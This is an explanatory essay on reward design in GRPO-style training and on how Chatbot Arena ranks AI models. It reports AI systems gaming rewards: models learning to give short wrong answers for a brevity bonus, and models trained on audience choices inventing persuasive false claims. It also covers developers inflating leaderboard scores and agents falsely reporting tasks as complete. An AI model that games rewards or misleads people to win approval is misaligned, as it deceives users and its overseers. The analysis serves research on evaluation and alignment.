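Equal influence is not enough if one reward is much easier to earn. Suppose a quick guess always earns a point for brevity, while a long solution earns a point for correctness 60 percent of the time. The guess is worth more on average, so any method that maximises the total will learn to guess. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for GRPO and observed it in practice. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, one of their models replied only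 "1", although the answer is 4. In their analysis, Dr. GRPO and separate standardisation failed in the same way, because the problem comes from adding the rewards together, not from comparing answers with each other.

Their fix gives credit for brevity only when the answer is also correct. With it, one model solved 58.1 percent of the problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0 percent when the rewards were simply added. The developer still has to decide which reward comes first. Li and colleagues try each reward briefly on its own and choose the one that changes the model least, because they expect an easily exploited reward to change it a lot. This method picked correctness in every case they tested.

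### Replacing scores with ranks

As a model improves, its answers to a prompt become more alike, and so do their scores. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges giving nearly every answer a score between 0.8 and 0.9, a form of grade compression. When the same judge scored the same answers repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as the scores of different answers did. Dividing by the scores' small standard deviation then mostly amplifies the judge's inconsistency. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found the same problem in image generation and called it an "illusory advantage".

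Several methods ask a judge to compare answers directly. Zhang and colleagues run a knockout tournament within each group of answers. They first compare every answer with a reference answer to seed the draw, so that two strong answers are unlikely to meet in the first round. The tournament takes far fewer comparisons than matching every answer with every other, and they found it almost as accurate. They also show the judge each pair in both orders, because AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) applies tournaments to long written answers.

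A follow-up, *ArenaFlow* (2026), turns the tournament places into rewards from 0 to 1 with the formula Harvard will use for percentile rank. Standardising these rewards always gives a group of four answers advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These fixed values limit the damage from an inflated score. In the earlier example, the best honest answer would come second and keep a positive advantage of 0.45.

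But ranks don't solve the problem of trivial differences. Four almost identical answers get the same spread of advantages as four very different ones, and if the judge can't tell them apart, which one the model learns from is random. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) accept this deliberately in *GOPO*, which ranks answers by a reward model's scores and spaces the advantages evenly from 2 to −2. They argue that because reward models learn from comparisons, their scores are more reliable for which answer is better than for how much better it is. In their experiments, models trained with GOPO reached GRPO's final reward earlier in training and usually beat GRPO-trained models when a judge compared them. GOPO also makes larger updates and moves the model away from its starting point faster, so some of the speedup may come from bigger steps.

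A single judge can also read the whole group of answers before scoring any of them. In *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average accuracy in ranking translations from 56 to 70 percent. However, the same answer can then get a different score depending on the other answers in its group.

### Why GRPO is usually not a tournament

When each reward depends only on its own answer, GRPO's answers don't really compete with each other. Suppose a right answer earns 11 and a wrong one earns 10. Without subtraction, training would push the model towards both almost equally, and the difference between them would show only after many samples. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes most of this noise.

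Subtracting the mean reward doesn't change what the model learns on average. If all answers had the same advantage, the pushes towards them would cancel out over many samples, because a model can't make every answer more likely at once. A developer can therefore subtract any number from an answer's reward without changing the average update, as long as the number doesn't depend on that answer. The mean reward of the *other* answers meets this condition. GRPO also includes the answer's own reward in the mean, but this only shrinks every update by the same proportion, which is a quarter in groups of four.

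The same answer may get a positive advantage in one group, because the other answers happened to be poor, and a negative one in the next. These differences average out, since the model can't choose its groups and its answers don't affect each other's rewards. A Harvard student, by contrast, can keep the gain by picking courses with weaker classmates. The averaging argument covers only the subtraction. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the average update, as the collapses above show.

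### Rewards that depend on the group

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when one answer affects the rewards of the others in its group. Such rewards are increasingly common. Training tends to make a model repeat itself, so developers may give an answer a bonus for differing from the rest of its group, or reward the group for covering many possibilities.

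Suppose a group has *K* answers, and having one particular answer in it raises the others' total reward by *e*. In effect, GRPO compares each answer with the mean reward of the other *K* − 1. The answer has raised that mean by *e*/(*K* − 1), and GRPO subtracts it. Apart from the overall size of the update, the answer's credit is therefore

own reward − *e*/(*K* − 1).

If the developer wants the highest total reward for the group, the credit should be

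own reward + *e*.

GRPO thus penalises an answer for helping the others and rewards it for hurting them. Workers in Lazear's model of sabotage have the same incentive, since lowering a rival's output helps them win. Each answer is generated without access to the others, so the harm isn't deliberate, but training favours ways of answering that tend to leave the rest of the group worse off. The weight on *e* is −1 in groups of two, −1/3 in groups of four and −1/7 in groups of eight. It approaches zero in very large groups, but an answer never gets credit for helping.

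A diversity bonus works worst in groups of two. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) showed that GRPO with two answers depends only on which has the higher reward. Two equally good answers both get the bonus if they differ, and neither gets it if they are identical. Their rewards are equal either way, so both advantages are zero and the bonus has no effect on training. When a bonus depends on pairs of answers like this, it has a third of its intended weight in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight, and no group size gives it half.

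Now suppose a model should answer a survey question as a population would, with 60 percent saying yes and 40 percent saying no. One suitable reward is twice the target share of the chosen answer, minus the share of groupmates who chose the same one. With two answers, the rewards are:

| The two answers | Reward for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Yes and yes | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Yes and no | 1.2 and 0.8 | 2.0 |
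| No and no | −0.2 and −0.2 | −0.4 |

The average total is highest when the model says yes exactly 60 percent of the time. But GRPO gets no signal when both answers in a pair match, and when they differ, "yes" always scores higher than "no", so the model learns to say yes every time. The penalty for repetition was supposed to prevent this, but it lowers both scores equally and cancels out.

Under a tournament reward, each answer's reward is the share of its groupmates that it beats. The total is fixed, so raising one answer's win rate lowers the others' by the same total amount. GRPO's penalty therefore pushes in the same direction as the reward and only amplifies it, by a factor of *K*/(*K* − 1), which is 2 in groups of two and about 1.14 in groups of eight. Gao and colleagues call this harmless when win rates are the only reward. If a developer adds another reward, such as one for correctness,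 the win rates will count for somewhat more than intended.

### Crediting an answer for what it adds

Gao and colleagues' alternative, Team-GRPO, asks how the group would have done without each answer. If *R* is the group's total reward and *R*₋ₖ is the total for the others, recalculated as if answer *k* had never existed, then

advantage of answer *k* = *R* − *R*₋ₖ × *K*/(*K* − 1).

Team-GRPO's advantage for an answer equals *K* times the amount by which the answer raises the group's average reward. Suppose a group contains two identical answers of quality 1 and a different one of quality 0.4, and each answer gets a bonus equal to the share of the others that differ from it. The rewards are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.4. Even without the division, GRPO discourages the third answer because it scored lowest. But without that answer, the other two would lose their bonuses and the average would fall from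 1.47 to 1.0. Team-GRPO therefore gives it an advantage of 1.4 and each duplicate −0.7.

When there are only two answers, removing one leaves the other with nothing to differ from. Gao and colleagues instead estimate what the pair would have scored with some other answer in place of the removed one, and subtract that estimate.

Raising the diversity bonus is a simpler way to fix GRPO, but it works only in some cases. If the bonus treats both answers in a pair alike, tripling it gives the right average update in groups of four, but no increase works in groups of two. When the reward multiplies an answer's quality by how different it is from the others, as in some published methods, no increase works exactly for any group size.

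Team-GRPO needs no extra computation from the reward model when the reward comes from comparing pairs, since the comparisons already exist. If a judge scores the whole group together, it has to rescore the remaining answers each time one is removed. The updates are also noisier, with up to about twice the variance in groups of four or more. Team-GRPO is unsuitable for pure win rates because their total can't rise, so crediting answers with their effect on the total would leave the model nothing to learn. Like any training method, it also inherits any flaws in the reward.

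### Survey answers and random primes

Gao and colleagues tested their theory on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from many countries. A 9-billion-parameter model had to reply as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. If 60 percent of people there had said yes, the model should say yes about 60 percent of the time. They trained it with the reward from the example above and tested it on 510 new questions. They measured error by summing the squared differences between the model's share and the population's share for each option. Before this training, the model's error was 0.20.

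| Method | 2 answers per group | 4 answers | 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Training with GRPO on groups of two answers left the model much worse than before, as the theory had predicted. On 97 percent of the test items, at least 90 percent of its replies were the same. Larger groups prevented the complete collapse, but the error stayed more than twice as high as with Team-GRPO. REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare answers within the group, had an error of 0.13, so the comparison caused the harm. These runs left out the division by the standard deviation. Restoring it made little difference in groups of two and slightly increased the error in groups of four, so leaving it out, which prevents collapse from small bonuses, does little here.

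The researchers also trained the model to write open-ended answers, with a reward that multiplied each answer's quality by how much it differed from the others in its group. They then had each version of the model answer 400 prompts from NoveltyBench, a test of variety, ten times each. The untrained model gave an average of 4.3 distinct answers per prompt. With training in groups of two, GRPO reduced this to 2.7, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.6. The GRPO model gave 23 in seven of ten tries when asked for a random prime number below 50. Increasing the weight on diversity made the GRPO model's answers more alike, because GRPO used the difference between two answers only to magnify the gap in their quality scores.

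GRPO produced the best single answer. The first of its ten answers averaged 9.0 for quality, compared with 8.5 under Team-GRPO and 7.6 before training. Someone who asks a question once may well prefer the GRPO model. Its lack of variety matters when one person wants several ideas, or when thousands of people ask the same thing and nearly all get the same reply.

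## Chatbot Arena: AI models competing for votes

GRPO compares several answers from one model, while the website Chatbot Arena has the public compare answers from different models. University researchers launched the site in May 2023 and later renamed it LMArena. It is now called Arena. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site then reveals the models' names, and votes cast after that don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked 427 models on its main text leaderboard, using 9.2 million votes.

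A high ranking brings a developer press coverage and attention from the industry. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, so it depends on some of the companies it ranks. Harvard's instructors similarly depend on the students they grade.

### From votes to scores

A model's share of wins would be an unfair score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a strength *β*. It turns the difference between two strengths into a chance of winning, with the same formula that reward models use for the scores of two answers. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and Arena converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

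probability of winning = 1/(1 + 10^(−lead/400)).

In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fifth with 1,507. With a 20-point lead, and leaving ties aside, Gemini's answer should be preferred to Claude's about 53 percent of the time (1/(1 + 10^−0.05) ≈ 0.53). The model in 15th place, 34 points behind Gemini, should still beat it 45 percent of the time.

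A model can't raise its score just by facing weaker opponents. A model with 1,400 points is expected to beat another 1,400-point model half the time and a 1,200-point model 76 percent of the time. If it wins at the expected rate against either one, its score stays at 1,400. Harvard's average percentile rank isn't adjusted in this way for the strength of a student's classmates.

Each score also has a margin of error. Against evenly matched opponents, the margin at the 95 percent confidence level is about ±22 points after 1,000 votes and about ±12 after 3,000. Arena now shows the best and worst rank each model could have, given these margins.

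Uneven numbers of votes can also make rankings less accurate. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Arena began giving more weight to less frequent battles in July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This makes the scores fairer to rarely shown models but widens the margins of error.

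### What a vote measures

Each voter asks a question, reads two answers, and picks the one they prefer. This is closer to everyday use than a multiple-choice exam, and the steady supply of new questions makes it harder for developers to prepare. But voters may not know which answer is correct, and they vote before finding out whether the advice works.

The questions also reflect who visits the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The site also rejected prompts longer than 12,000 characters, which ruled out questions about long documents.

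Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla engineer, grew suspicious when a Gemini model led the ranking by a wide margin but did worse in his own use. Claude 3.5, one of the best models he had tried, ranked much lower, as The Decoder reported. This is one expert's experience, and his needs may differ from the average voter's.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, examined whether the ranking was reliable. Cohere has models on the leaderboard, so it had a stake in the answer. The researchers combined data from several sources, covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025.

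Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. The researchers looked for these models by collecting 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asking the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, all from the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. The counts are approximate because a model can name the wrong developer. Each developer could see the scores privately and publish only the model it liked best.

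Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to win 64 percent of battles against an average version. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions. The two figures can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more versions never lowers the expected best score. A 100-point gain from testing ten versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points.

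Arena replied that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this would vanish as new votes came in. A rough calculation with bell-curve errors supports Arena on how much luck can add:

| Versions tested | Votes for each | Lead of the highest scorer over the average version | Lead with fresh votes only |
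|---|---|---|---|
| 10 identical | 1,000 | 17 points | 0 |
| 27 identical | 3,000 | 13 points | 0 |
| 50 identical | 3,000 | 14 points | 0 |
| 10 whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points | 3,000 | 32 points | 29 points |

In the last row, most of the lead remains because the developer has found a version that voters really prefer. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find such versions. But a version that voters prefer is not necessarily more useful.

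In live tests, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, and a 17-point gap is about what chance would produce. But a developer who publishes the higher score still benefits from that chance.

Two slightly different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. This gap is less likely to be due to chance, although the margins of error still overlapped slightly.

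Private testing is also unfair if only some developers know about it. Singh and colleagues found no private models from universities, and Cohere had tested none before the study. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could take part if there was capacity. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

### Votes as training data

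Each battle can also give a developer a real user's prompt to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9 percent. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9 percent and that the study had left out the open-weight ones. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since the study's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6 percent.

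Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka ever exceeded 3.3 percent. Arena said that it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but the practice also gives the leading developers more data. Testing private versions brings in still more. When Cohere tested three versions instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

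To estimate how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena data making up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5 to 42.7 to 49.9 percent. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, in the same order.

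Arena objected that an AI judge's choices on 500 fixed prompts are not votes on Arena. ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6 percent with Arena's, but the correlation may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The MMLU results are also weak evidence that the gain was worthless, because practice in conversation could make a model more helpful without teaching it new facts. The experiment does show that Arena data can help a model a great deal on similar prompts, and 7.3 percent of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

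The changing mix of prompts creates a problem for older models, because a retired model keeps the results it earned on old prompts while models still in use are judged on new ones. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in English fell from over 80 percent to nearly 50 percent. Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues retired one before the prompts changed, which changed the final ranking.

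### The two Llama 4 Mavericks

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. Users were confused because the model they tried seemed worse than some models ranked below it. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have used a slightly different version on Arena, "optimized for conversationality".

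Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to people (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of its battles so that anyone could read the answers, and added the publicly available version to the leaderboard. In November 2026 that version ranked 260th. Newer models account for much of the fall, but Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B and a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 also ranked above it.

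Luck can't explain much of the difference. Arena's public ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, includes an example table where the experimental version scores 1,067, just above Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its margin of error is ±8 points, which requires about 7,500 votes. Even if Meta had chosen the luckiest of 27 identical versions after that many votes each, luck would have added only about 8 points. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash is 161st, 99 places above the released Maverick. The two rankings may treat style differently, but voters evidently preferred the customised version.

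### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Scores of unreleased versions stay private, and developers can withdraw a version during testing |
| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, though Arena's capacity sets one in practice |
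| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the rankings | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena can adjust them, partly for users' experience |
| Disclose which models have left the leaderboard | A public list of models retired from battles |

Arena has therefore fully adopted only the last recommendation, though other changes address some of the same concerns. Since September 2025, it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after release. This reduces the benefit of a lucky test, but the votes from before release may still count. If Arena pooled 3,000 of those with 2,000 new ones, 60 percent of the lucky gain would remain.

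In response to the Maverick episode, Arena also requires any developer that wants a score published before a model's release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it has been retested.

The extra weight for rare battles makes the scores depend less on how often Arena shows each model, but it doesn't address unequal access to prompts. In April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The current version no longer mentions this, but still allows adjustments that could have the same effect.

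Arena has also changed how it handles votes. Since September 2025, it has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, and it now corrects for both biases.

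### Adjusting for style

Voters may prefer long, neatly formatted answers even when the content is no better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + e^−(*β* of A − *β* of B + *γz*)).

Here *z* measures the difference in style between the answers, and *γ* measures how much voters care about it. For length, *z* starts from the difference in length divided by the total length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The method adds similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. It estimates *γ* and all the models' strengths together, so if longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, that effect is included in *γ* rather than in the models' scores.

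Length mattered much more than formatting. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose and tied for first on hard prompts. This fits Karpathy's impression of Claude. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

The adjustment can correct too much or too little. An answer may be long because it shows its working, and the formula may wrongly treat part of the benefit of that working as an effect of style. The formula also can't remove the effect of anything it doesn't measure, such as flattery or unjustified confidence. By August 2025, Arena was adjusting for style by default, except on its search leaderboard, where it had found that style affected votes differently.

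### Luck, taste and usefulness

A new version of a model may score higher because it was lucky, because its developer tuned it to voters' taste, or because it is more useful. Collecting more votes on the same version can rule out luck, but the new voters probably have the same tastes as the old ones, so their votes can't show whether the model is more useful or just more to their taste. Answering that takes evidence from outside the vote, like the evidence that later courses at the Air Force Academy provided about calculus grades.

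| Reason for the higher score | With fresh votes | After adjusting for style | On tests of accuracy or real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | The gain disappears | The gain disappears with fresh votes | No gain |
| Taste | The gain remains | The gain shrinks if it came from a style the formula measures | No gain, and possibly a loss |
| Usefulness | The gain remains | Most of the gain should remain | A gain, if the test covers what improved |

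A single version can benefit from all three, so the question is usually how much each one helped. Testing identical copies isolates luck, as in the test with Aya-Vision-8B. For Maverick, the large number of votes points to taste or usefulness. Users' disappointment doesn't show which one, because they were using the other version. Judging the experimental version's usefulness would require testing it on work with checkable results.

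Arena now collects some evidence of this kind. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, tracks what happens when people give AI agents real tasks, such as whether users download the resulting files, complain or try again. In October it added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. These measures depend less on how an answer reads, but they can go wrong too. Until September 2026, Agent Arena's measure of how well a model follows corrections gave credit for fixing a mistake after a user pointed it out. A model therefore had to make mistakes to earn any credit, and making more gave it more chances. Arena now assesses every turn it can judge.

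Harder questions can also separate models that seem equally good in casual conversation. Since November 2025, an "Expert" leaderboard has used only the 5.5 percent of prompts that require the most expertise. On the main text leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 1,502, one point below Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on the leaderboard nine months earlier. Either the newer model is no better at everyday chat, or most voters' questions are too easy to reveal the difference.

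A ranking with different users provides another check. Scale AI, which supplies training data, runs one that also adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. According to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), the site encourages users to continue their conversation with the model they preferred. This gives voters some reason to choose a model they would want to use, though they are still voting on first impressions.

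### Training models to win an audience

A model trained directly on an audience's choices might learn to mislead that audience. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The title alludes to a Scott Alexander essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign messages from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 different people, each of whom commented on both versions and chose one.

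El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning applies best-of-n to two versions of a message, then trains the model on the one that most of the audience chose. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what each person thought of the two versions. This can teach the model which parts of a message worked.

The researchers trained each model on 1,024 items per task and tested it on 1,024 others. GPT-4o checked the messages against the original descriptions, biographies and articles. The table shows the results for models trained with text feedback, which won over the audience slightly more often on average.

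| Task and model | Audience choices won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 percent | 0.9 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 percent | 2.3 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 percent | 5.7 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 percent | 5.1 percent | 6.4 percent |
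| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 percent | 1.7 percent | 4.8 percent |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 percent | 7.8 percent | 5.5 percent |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also increased for both models. Counting both training methods, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons and fell in the two for Llama's social media disinformation.

Some of the errors were small and plausible. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from the reported 78 to 80. The models made these errors even though El and Zou had explicitly told them to stay truthful.

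The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look larger and more consistent than it was. The 188.6 percent rise in social media disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. Llama's 6.3-point gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised its deceptive marketing by only 5.7 percent. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

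Some of the increases may also be due to chance. If each test item had one message, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which is too small a change to mean much. Its misleading social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is very unlikely to be chance. Llama's fall from about 80 to 57 is also fairly large, so training on an audience's choices doesn't always make a model less truthful.

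It is also uncertain whether the misleading claims won over the audience. After rejection fine-tuning, the share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, but the audience chose its pitches over the untrained model's only 50.1 percent of the time. El and Zou could test how much the audience's taste contributed to the rise by training another copy on versions chosen at random. If that copy became equally misleading, the retraining itself would be the more likely cause.

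The simulated audience predicted people's choices in the one case El and Zou checked. People preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. The gain is therefore unlikely to be luck. But these people were comparing pitches, not buying anything. A real customer who expected a silicone case could return it and leave a bad review, which would make the false claim less profitable. El and Zou did not run a similar check for the campaign messages or social media posts, so the reported gains in votes and engagement reflect only GPT-4o-mini's choices.
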